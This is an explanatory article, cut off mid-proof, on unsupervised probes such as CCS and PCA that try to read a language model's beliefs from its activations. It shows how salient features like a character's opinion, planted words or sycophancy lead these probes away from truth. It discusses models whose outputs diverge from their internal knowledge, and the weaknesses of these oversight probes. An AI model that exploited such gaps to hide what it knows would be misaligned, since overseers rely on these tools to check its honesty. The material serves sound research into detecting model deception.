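# Listing the competing true/false splits in a language model's activations and choosing the one that tracks truth

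## Background: reading a model's beliefs from its activations

A belief probe is a tool that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement, to determine whether the model treats the statement as true. Developers want such tools because a model can produce false text even when its internal computation contains the information needed to answer correctly. They train most probes on examples that people have labeled true or false. An unsupervised belief probe uses unlabeled examples and searches for a way to split them into two groups that behaves as a true/false split should, for instance by putting a statement and its negation in different groups.

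Many features besides truth put a statement and its negation on opposite sides, such as what a particular person would say about each question, or the opinion of a political party. These features are truth-like, meaning they obey the same consistency rules as truth. Each gives a split, a division of the questions into two groups with neither labelled "true". Unsupervised methods tend to return the split that is most prominent in the activations, which may not track truth. The alternative is to list the competing splits, check the list, and then choose one. Statisticians have built tools for the listing step, called alternative, constrained and subspace clustering. Researchers have tested some steps in this approach on language models, but others only on different kinds of data.

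### Activations and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. These intermediate vectors are called activations. For belief probes, researchers usually take the vector at one layer and one token, most often the last, because that vector can draw on the whole statement.

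A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has its own weights, and training it does not change the network's. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The error falls because the deeper layers, which receive no new information about the image, put the existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

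A linear probe computes $\theta^{\top}\phi+b$ by multiplying each number in the activation vector $\phi$ by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant $b$. The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement lies. Linear probes take little enough compute for practical use, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes them among the baselines for monitoring Google's models. Researchers have also pushed activations along such directions to change a model's behaviour. It is less clear why so much in a deep, nonlinear network can be read linearly, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes one explanation.

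*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the known weaknesses of this method. A basic one is that a successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the model uses it.

### Why look for beliefs without human labels

A direction for correctness is easy to find with labels. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computes one as an average displacement from fifty labelled examples. This direction separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

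Human supervision becomes unreliable on questions that people cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot detect. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites experimental evidence of both problems and predicts that they will grow as models take on harder work. A supervised probe has the same weakness because its labels also come from people.

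Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge. Its original framing, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts, contrasts a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The human simulator reports a simulated belief, the model's representation of what somebody else holds true. The two give the same answers wherever the judge is right, so a training set containing only questions that people answer correctly cannot distinguish them. Wrong labels are worse because they favour the human simulator.

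One response is to train a probe on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that it also works on hard ones. Another is to use an unsupervised method, which needs no labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025) write in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the advantage of this approach is that it does not assume the model's truth values agree with human ones.

"Belief" is a strong word for what such a probe finds. Burns and colleagues say the probe can succeed only if the model is capable of evaluating whether an input is true and actually does so while processing it. Nobody knows precisely when both conditions hold. Researchers also disagree about how much information models contain that their outputs don't reveal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* gives its answer, "Mostly Not", in the rest of its title.

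### Contrast pairs and normalisation

Burns and colleagues built their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. The method uses contrast pairs, each of which is one question written twice with opposite answers. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Are cats mammals? Yes." and "Are cats mammals? No." The usual notation is $x_i^+$ for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $x_i^-$ for the "No" version. Other opposite answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review, work equally well. The person building the pair does not need to know which version is true.

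The two versions differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the last word leaves a large mark on the activations. A probe that simply detected "Yes" would give opposite and confident verdicts on every pair while knowing nothing about cats. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two sets of activations separately:

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+)=\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-)=\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-$$

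Here $\mu^+$ is the average activation over all the "Yes" versions and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" versions. The method also rescales the vectors, which matters less.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activations have only two numbers. The larger records the last word and the smaller records truth. We can compare the cat question with "Is 22+59=237?", a question from Burns and colleagues whose answer is no.

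| Statement | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes. | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No. | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes. | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No. | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" average is (5, 0) and the "No" average is (−5, 0). Subtracting each average from its own group of activations removes the effect of the last word and leaves the part that depends on truth. The contrast difference of a question is its normalised "Yes" activation minus its normalised "No" activation, which is (0, 2) for the cats question and (0, −2) for the sum.

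This works because one answer is "Yes" and the other is "No". If the answer to every question in the set were "Yes", the averages would also contain the truth signal, and subtracting them would remove it along with the effect of the last word. Canavan and colleagues list unbalanced training sets among the hazards for methods like CCS, and someone without the labels cannot check whether a set is balanced.

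### The CCS loss

CCS passes the output of a linear probe through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, stands for the probability that statement $x$ is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions. For one question the loss is

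$$\underbrace{\left[p(x^+)-\bigl(1-p(x^-)\bigr)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would meet this condition but be useless. The confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25 for that probe, because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. A probe that gave both statements a probability of zero would also be useless, and although its confidence term would be zero, its consistency term would be 1, the maximum.

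For the cat pair, a half-trained probe with $\theta=(0,2)$ and $b=0.5$ gives the "Yes" statement a score of $2\times1+0.5=2.5$, which the sigmoid turns into 0.924. The "No" statement scores −1.5, which becomes 0.182. The probabilities add up to 1.106, so the consistency term is about 0.011. The confidence term is the smaller probability squared, or 0.033, and the total is about 0.045. Further training would move $b$ towards zero and lengthen $\theta$, which would shrink both terms.

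To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. For the cat pair, this gives $(0.924+0.818)/2=0.87$. Reversing the probe's direction to $\theta=(0,-2)$ swaps the two probabilities for the cat pair, leaves the loss unchanged, and flips every answer. CCS therefore finds a split but not the polarity bit, which specifies which side means "true". Burns and colleagues sketched a way to recover this bit using conjunctions of statements, but in their evaluations they used whichever polarity scored better against the labels.

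Fry and colleagues noticed that the prediction rule reduces to something simpler. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when

$$\theta^{\top}\bigl(\tilde\phi(x^+)-\tilde\phi(x^-)\bigr)>0$$

The constant $b$ drops out, leaving only the contrast difference. They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, the outputs from a model's encoder looked far more confident than its decoder's, but accuracy was 52% with the encoder and 98% with the decoder.

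In experiments by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly (with its answers calibrated to an even balance of labels) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When they put a string of absurdly wrong answers before the questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy stayed at 83.8%. This could mean that the model kept its knowledge of the right answers even when the prefix misled its output. But they report that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model more than misled it.

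Later tests of CCS gave mixed results. Schouten and Bloem ran it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got 99% accuracy on statements about cities but 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they trained the probe with only one of the two loss terms, accuracy on the cities data fell to 70% with consistency alone but only to 98% with confidence alone. So the confidence term both rules out the useless 0.5 solution and draws the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a great deal.

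Fry and colleagues compared several loss functions on the same contrast pairs and concluded that the choice of pairs matters more than the choice of loss function. In their tests, CCS averaged 71% accuracy and a plain statistical method averaged 73%. Random directions reached 64%, no doubt partly because the scoring uses whichever polarity gives the higher accuracy.

### Clustering, k-means and PCA

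If only contrast differences decide the answer, one can skip the probe and cluster the differences directly, which means sorting them into groups without labels. Clustering aims to make the members of a group more similar to each other than to outsiders, so the result depends on how one measures similarity. For example, the same animals can be grouped by size or by diet, and both groupings are valid, but most clustering algorithms return only one grouping.

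The best-known algorithm, k-means, takes the number of groups $k$ as given and looks for the grouping that keeps points close to the average of their own group:

$$\min_{S_1,\dots,S_k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{d\in S_j}\lVert d-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of group $S_j$. It starts from guessed centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. With the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the opening round gives {1} and {2, 9, 10}. The centres move to 1 and 7, the number 2 changes sides, and the procedure settles on {1, 2} and {9, 10}. It can also settle on a worse grouping if the starting centres are unlucky, so users run it several times. Because the total spread of the data is fixed, keeping groups tight is the same as pushing their averages far apart.

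Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions in the data instead of groups. It creates "new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance" (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, given by the unit vector $w$ that maximises $w^{\top}\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. The second has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), and each later component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all earlier ones. A feature's salience is the share of variance it accounts for.

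PCA can be used for clustering by splitting the points at zero along a component. Burns and colleagues did this with the first component of the contrast differences and reached 70.1% accuracy, slightly below CCS. They saw a drawback in relying on variance, which depends partly on arbitrary scaling, since a network can stretch one direction and compensate in the next layer without changing its behaviour. Their other variant looks for a direction along which the spread within two clusters is small relative to the overall spread. Stretching does not affect this ratio, and the variant reached 70.2%.

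Ding and He proved, and *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) summarises, that the principal components from PCA solve a relaxed version of k-means in which points may belong to groups by degrees. In this relaxed problem, $k$ groups correspond to $k-1$ components, so two groups correspond to the first component alone. Using both PCA and k-means on the same contrast differences is therefore a weaker cross-check than it looks.

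### Burns's four hypotheses

Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, did not expect unmodified CCS to find the beliefs of a model that knew more than people do. Such a model would presumably still represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that instead. His 2022 proposal for avoiding this problem rests on four hypotheses.

1. **The model consistently represents few truth-like features.** When predicting text, it helps to represent whether a claim is true and whether people think so. It rarely helps to represent what Bill Gates would think of it, unless the prompt brings him up.
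2. **Researchers can find and list them all.** Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature with something like CCS, then another that also achieves a low loss but is uncorrelated with the one already found, and continuing in that way.
3. **The model's own view is on the list.** A good predictor that sees a run of correct answers to hard questions should expect more correct answers, so it has a use for a feature that tracks correctness.
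4. **A few more bits pick it out, without human labels.** Burns imagined between one and three bits, and sketched tests that might supply them.

Under the last hypothesis, each further bit halves the list, so even 1,024 candidates need only ten bits. But if the right candidate is missing from the list, no selection method can choose it. Success therefore depends mostly on whether the list is complete and whether the model's own view is present.

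An early reader of the proposal agreed that a capable model would in some sense represent the truth, but doubted that it would do so simply, especially for things no human understands. In this reader's view, the test is whether "report the truth" is easier to decode from the activations than "give whatever answer minimises the training loss". Burns estimated a roughly 75 to 80% chance that future models would represent truth in the required way, with most of that probability depending on developers being able to adjust the prompt or the training to bring it about. The reader also thought such a representation more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level.

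### The four-group example

A small invented data set illustrates the competing splits. A character named Alice gives her opinion on every question, similar to the experiments of Canavan and colleagues, where a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Let $a=+1$ if Alice says "Yes" and $a=-1$ if she says "No". Let $t=+1$ if the true answer is "Yes" and $t=-1$ if it is "No". The questions fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of $a$ and $t$, so Alice is right half the time. Without noise, the contrast difference of each question is $(3a,\;t,\;0.5\,at)$.

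| Alice's answer | True answer | $a$ | $t$ | Contrast difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1 | +1 | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| Yes | No | +1 | −1 | (3, −1, −0.5) |
| No | Yes | −1 | +1 | (−3, 1, −0.5) |
| No | No | −1 | −1 | (−3, −1, 0.5) |

The variances of the three coordinates are 9, 1 and 0.25, so Alice's opinion accounts for 88% of the total variance, truth for 10%, and whether Alice is right for 2%. Real contrast differences would scatter around these four points.

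The last coordinate, whether Alice is right, survives the subtraction because the invented model stores it with a plus sign after "Yes" and a minus sign after "No". Without that sign change it would cancel, since whether Alice is right is the same for both statements of a contrast pair. A probe that read this coordinate would answer "Yes" whenever Alice is right and "No" whenever she is wrong. This third split is a by-product of two meaningful features and doesn't represent anyone's opinion.

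Four groups can be split in two in seven ways. Four of these splits separate one group from the other three. The remaining three divide the questions in half by Alice's answer, by the true answer, or by whether Alice is right. If the normalised "Yes" activation is half the contrast difference and the "No" activation is the negative of that, then any linear probe with $b=0$ gives the two statements probabilities that add up to 1. The consistency term is then zero in every direction, so it can't be used to distinguish the true answer from Alice's.

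## Why unsupervised methods settle on the most prominent split

In the four-group example, every direction satisfies the consistency term of the CCS loss equally well, so in practice the split a probe finds depends mostly on variance. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance by definition, and CCS tends to end up near that direction because of its confidence term.

### How the CCS loss relates to variance

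Choose a direction $w$ and measure how far along it the two normalised activations of a contrast pair lie:

$$X=w^{\top}\tilde\phi(x^+),\qquad Y=w^{\top}\tilde\phi(x^-)$$

Along this direction the contrast difference is $X-Y$. Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and multiplying out the squares gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\underbrace{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}\;-\;\bigl(E[X]-E[Y]\bigr)^2$$

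The final part is zero because normalisation has set the averages of $X$ and $Y$ to zero. The confidence part is large when the activations are far from zero. The consistency part is positive when $X$ and $Y$ usually have opposite signs, and it grows with the magnitudes of $X$ and $Y$.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) uses this expansion to explain why CCS favours salient features. Large, opposite values of $X$ and $Y$ raise the variance and lower both terms of the CCS loss. The variance and the loss don't match exactly, because CCS passes its scores through the sigmoid. Doubling an already large score barely changes the loss but quadruples that score's contribution to the variance.

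The expansion had appeared a year earlier in a post by Emmons (2023), *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, who credits it to Nora Belrose. Emmons wanted to explain why, in the results of Burns and colleagues, PCA on the contrast differences reached 97% of CCS's accuracy and the variant that looks for two tight clusters reached 98%. He attributes nearly all of CCS's performance to the contrast pairs. If the pairs differ mainly in truth, the contrast differences vary mainly with truth, and any method that looks for high-variance directions will find it. He compares this with older work on word vectors, in which PCA on ten differences such as "she" minus "he" produced a direction for gender.

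Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two CCS loss terms and measured how much of each probe's direction lay within the first few principal components of the activations. On film reviews, with 30 random starting points, the directions of probes trained on the consistency term alone lay almost entirely outside those components. Probes trained on the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component (1 would mean the same direction). Probes trained with the full CCS loss fell between the two.

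The consistency term does badly on its own because a probe can satisfy it without detecting anything. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, a probe of ordinary length along that direction gives every statement a probability near 0.5, which satisfies the term.

CCS and PCA can still come apart. The difference shows up when Schouten and Bloem take activations at the full stop that ends a statement instead of at the answer word:

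| Data set | PCA, first component | CCS, median of 30 starts | Consistency part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
| Cities | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

PCA still captured truth in these cases, in the fourth component for the comparisons and in the second for the other two, with accuracies of 94%, 97% and 92%. The last column comes from one of their methods, which in effect ranks directions by the consistency part of the variance and ignores the confidence part.

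PCA can favor a direction along which the two members of a pair do not oppose each other at all over one that tracks truth. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ vary independently along one direction, each with variance 4. The contrast differences then have variance 8, all of it from the confidence part. Along a truth direction with $X=-Y=\pm1$, the variance is only 4, half from each part, so PCA picks the first direction. Emmons's 97% is an average, so it doesn't reveal cases like these. Discarding the confidence part removes directions that are prominent without being consistent, but it doesn't remove a prominent feature that is consistent, such as Alice's opinion.

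### The four-group example

In the example, the normalised activations are plus and minus half the contrast difference, which makes the parts easy to calculate.

| Direction | $X$ and $Y$ | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's opinion | ±1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 88% |
| Truth | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Whether Alice is right | ±0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2% |

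All three features are perfectly consistent, so the two parts are equal in every row, and only the scale differs. The three coordinates are uncorrelated, so the variance along a direction $w=(w_1,w_2,w_3)$ of length 1 is $9w_1^2+w_2^2+0.25w_3^2$, which is largest when $w=(\pm1,0,0)$. PCA therefore splits the questions by Alice's answer, and since she is right half the time, its accuracy is 50%.

The true/false split does worse under k-means than the variances suggest, ranking sixth out of seven. The average squared distance from a point to the centre of its cluster, which k-means tries to minimise, is 1.25 if we split by Alice's answer, 6.83 for each of the four splits that separate one group from the other three, 9.25 if we split by truth, and 10 if we split by whether Alice is right.

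The direction CCS finds depends on where training starts. With $b=0$ and a probe of length 2, the loss is 0.002 along Alice's direction, 0.072 along the truth direction and 0.143 along the third. A truth probe of length 6 would also reach 0.002, and a long enough probe can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero along any of the three. The minimum of the loss therefore doesn't favour Alice's direction, but a given amount of training lowers the loss more along it.

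A probe can still settle on truth if it starts close enough to it. If we ignore the small third coordinate and keep $b$ at zero, each training step strengthens whichever split the probe already makes and weakens the other. A probe with weights $(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ splits the questions by Alice's answer if $1.5|\theta_1|>0.5|\theta_2|$ and by truth if the inequality is reversed. Training therefore leads to Alice's opinion from (0.3, 0.5) but to the truth from (0.1, 0.5). If starting directions are random, about one in five leads to the truth, because its weight on truth is more than three times its weight on Alice. From this example, we would expect CCS to give two kinds of answer from different starting points, with the prominent feature the more common.

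A probe trained on labels can still read a feature that has low variance, and in the example it would read truth perfectly. Real models have more extreme cases. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used labels to find the direction in a Gemma model that best separates sycophantic responses from others. That direction separated them cleanly but accounted for only 0.1% of the variance. After it was removed, the first principal component accounted for 46.6% of the remaining variance. These figures are for ordinary activations, and taking contrast differences would cancel some of the larger features, but PCA alone would have had little chance of finding the sycophancy direction.

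### Adding a distracting word

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this problem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that any split of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss, then tested which splits the methods find in practice. To do this, they planted a second feature in the prompts and checked whether the probes separated the questions by that feature. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all of them, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the seed with the lowest loss.

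One experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review "positive" in one statement and "negative" in the other. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both statements for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. Without these words, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, though others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

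The effect varied with the model and the data. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, the first principal component still tracked the correct answer and the second tracked the added word, so PCA and k-means still did well. CCS sometimes found the correct answer and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected throughout. On T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods were near chance on the topic task, although a probe trained on labels could solve it.

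Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment on newer, smaller models. On Mistral-7B with the added words, a probe trained on labels reached 94% accuracy, while CCS averaged 53% and PCA 51%. As a remedy, they propose cluster normalisation, which groups the questions by shared features like these words before normalising.

A reader questioned this result under a post about the work, because "Banana" appears in both members of a pair and should cancel. The explanation that emerged there is that models also store combinations of features, which can change sign with the answer word like the third coordinate in the four-group example. Suppose a model has a coordinate that is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

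| Added word | Value after "positive" | Value after "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Half the "positive" statements have the value +1 and half −1, so their average is zero and normalisation removes nothing. The contrast difference then shows which word the researchers added. Logicians call this kind of combination an exclusive or. Laurito and colleagues give the same account algebraically and cite evidence that language models represent such combinations along separate directions.

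Whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on the combination of the answer word and the review, and reverses when the answer word changes. A meaningless combination of the answer word and another feature can have the same form, so a probe that uses only contrast differences cannot distinguish the two by form. Removing every feature the two statements share, if that were possible, would therefore not be enough to isolate truth.

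### Adding somebody's opinion

Prompts in a real data set are unlikely to end with "Banana" or "Shed", and a developer who saw those words would delete them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. Before each film review, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, and after the review it gave her randomly chosen verdict. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. The CCS probes didn't split into two groups this time. Plots of the contrast differences showed two large clusters for Alice's verdict, each containing smaller clusters for the sentiment, much as in the four-group example.

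A single mention of her opinion produced the pattern in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the pattern appeared only after several repetitions, and even then CCS often found the right answer. The researchers suspect that T5-FLAN-XXL's additional training made it more robust.

They caution that the probe may have tracked Alice's opinion or something simpler, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her verdict matched the one at the end of the prompt. Both explanations predict the same split, so although the experiment shows that a probe can find a prominent feature instead of truth, it doesn't show that the feature was a simulated belief.

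Their third experiment comes closer to a simulated belief, because Alice never gives an opinion on the question itself. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and the prompt began with three worked examples. In the modified version, Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, in which case she answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test questions were about companies. The researchers fixed the polarity using only the other half, so a probe that followed Alice's answers would get the company questions wrong.

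On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did this but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means kept high accuracy on the company questions, although plots of the contrast differences showed four clusters that could be divided either way. T5-FLAN-XXL got both kinds of question right. T5-11B mostly separated companies from everything else, whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's dislike of them.

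Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate and none followed Alice's rule, while PCA was 100% accurate on the company questions. The rule did affect the models' answers when they were asked directly. Accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. In this case, an unsupervised probe recovered the correct answer while the model gave a wrong one, as the probe's inventors had hoped.

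Laurito and colleagues think the discrepancy is most likely due to model size. Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and the smaller model may not represent Alice's opinion as prominently. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve. But the evidence for this is limited to one large model from 2022 and three small ones, and these models differ in much more than size.

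The explicit opinion also had a weaker effect in their tests. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy and PCA 68%, compared with 85% for a labelled probe. Most of the CCS probes were at chance on the true sentiment, and few had switched to predicting Alice's opinion. Probes on other small models predicted her opinion more often, though less often than probes on Chinchilla had.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two unrelated methods that are each 70% accurate would agree on 58% of questions, since both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. In every case, averaged over ten CCS seeds, CCS and PCA agreed more often than unrelated methods with the same accuracies would. The researchers take this as evidence that the consistency term contributes little. It is weaker evidence than the results with planted features, because two methods that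 both tracked truth and struggled with the same hard questions would also agree more often than unrelated ones.

In their post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues estimate a more than 95% chance that CCS will be of no direct help in aligning AI systems, and a 70% chance that the same is true of the wider family of unsupervised consistency methods. They also describe a failed experiment in which they wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They expected CCS to find the beliefs of people who hold that stance, but got only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They suggest several possible causes, including bugs and a model too weak to notice the pattern, and most of them still thought the original idea was 90 to 95% likely to be right.

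### Prominent features that nobody added

The planted features don't show whether ordinary data contain anything comparable. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a data set of questions about cause and effect, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. CCS was close to chance on COPA, and PCA's first component scored 54%. The researchers looked at the questions with the largest values along the most consistent direction and saw that it separated bad events from good ones, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" near the other. The second most consistent direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

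The two options in a COPA question happen to differ in sentiment, meaning how pleasant they are, and the model represents that difference more strongly than the difference in plausibility. The true/false split was the second most prominent, so a method that returns only one split would never report it.

The wording of a prompt can change the order too. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla about common misconceptions, with and without an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The unsupervised methods were more accurate with the instruction, especially PCA and k-means. Laurito and colleagues found the same on Mistral-7B with a different set of claims. PCA's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% when they added the instruction, while a probe trained with labels scored 81% either way. The instruction therefore made the answers more prominent in the activations,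 but no easier for a linear probe to read. Without labels, a developer has no obvious way to know which prompt makes truth the most prominent feature.

### Tests from 2026

Unsupervised methods have done well on standard benchmarks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that searching for labels the model can predict from one another is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judging helpfulness. Canavan and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are too easy, partly because they often have no feature more salient than truth. They built data sets with a more salient feature and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting the model, and a probe trained on labelled number comparisons.

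One group of tests used GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. The researchers then altered the questions in one of three ways. They chose the favoured or altered solution at random, so the change carried no information about correctness.

| Added feature | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
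|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reports a professor's answer, which matches one solution | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra or different punctuation marks | Less than 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

The researchers' explanation is that the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense. This fits the variance account, but they inferred the order of salience from the losses it is meant to explain. A stronger test would first measure each feature's share of the variance, then use it to predict the loss.

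The other data sets needed no additions. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods' answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except certain ensembles, which combine many PCA probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

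The labelled probe failed on LIAR, as the other methods did, even though its labels came from an easy task unrelated to politics. Putting a direct question in the prompt was not enough to make factual correctness the dominant feature, which rules out one of the simplest fixes a developer might try.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for variance-based methods. The method reads the activations at each option of a multiple-choice question and compares the correct option with the average of the others. When eight models from five families were instructed to give wrong answers, a direction computed from questions the model had answered correctly identified the right option 70 to 87% of the time, where chance is 25%. Dingeto says the direction can be approximated without labels by subtracting the average activation across each question's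 options and taking the first principal component. With two options, this would be nearly the same as PCA on contrast differences.

So on ordinary test questions, truth can still be the most prominent difference between the options in current open models. Dingeto argues that comparing options within a question addresses the worry about salient features. The comparison does help with features that all the options share, such as the topic, but it would not remove features that differ between options, such as a professor's endorsement of one option or the pleasantness of an event in COPA.

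Scale also remains a difficulty. A few very large coordinates dominate the activations of some models. On Gemma-3, even the labelled version of the method was right only 39% of the time, which Dingeto raised to 74% by standardising the activations. In the four-group example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would make all seven splits equally good for k-means, because each feature has its own coordinate. In a real model, a feature is usually spread across many coordinates, so rescaling them one at a time doesn't necessarily make the features equal. Farquhar and colleagues rescaled their activations this way, and the probes still found "Banana" and "Shed".

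## Deciding which splits the activations support

Listing the competing splits requires a rule for which splits to include. The consistency condition behind CCS is too weak to be that rule, because it excludes almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any labelling of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss, and with a typical number of questions a linear probe can produce nearly all of these labellings. A usable list needs further conditions, and each of them could exclude the split that tracks truth.

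### Any labelling can reach the lowest loss

Take a set of questions and label each one "yes" or "no" in any way at all, for instance by tossing a coin. Let $h_i$ be 1 if question $i$ gets "yes" and 0 if it gets "no". Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" statement the probability $p(x_i^+)=h_i$ and the "No" statement the probability $p(x_i^-)=1-h_i$. The two terms of its loss are

$$\bigl[h_i-\bigl(1-(1-h_i)\bigr)\bigr]^2=0,\qquad \min\{h_i,\,1-h_i\}^2=0$$

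The confidence term is zero because either $h_i$ or $1-h_i$ is zero for each question. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its averaged prediction for each question is $h_i$, so its answers are the coin tosses.

The proof is short because the CCS loss is computed separately for each question, using only the two statements in its pair. The loss therefore doesn't penalize a probe for answering "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and "no" to "Are dogs mammals?"

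The other theorem starts from an existing probe, with any loss, and turns it into a probe for a different labelling without changing the loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, replace both of the pair's probabilities, $p$, with $1-p$. The consistency term stays the same because

$$\bigl[(1-p^+)+(1-p^-)-1\bigr]^2=\bigl[p^++p^--1\bigr]^2$$

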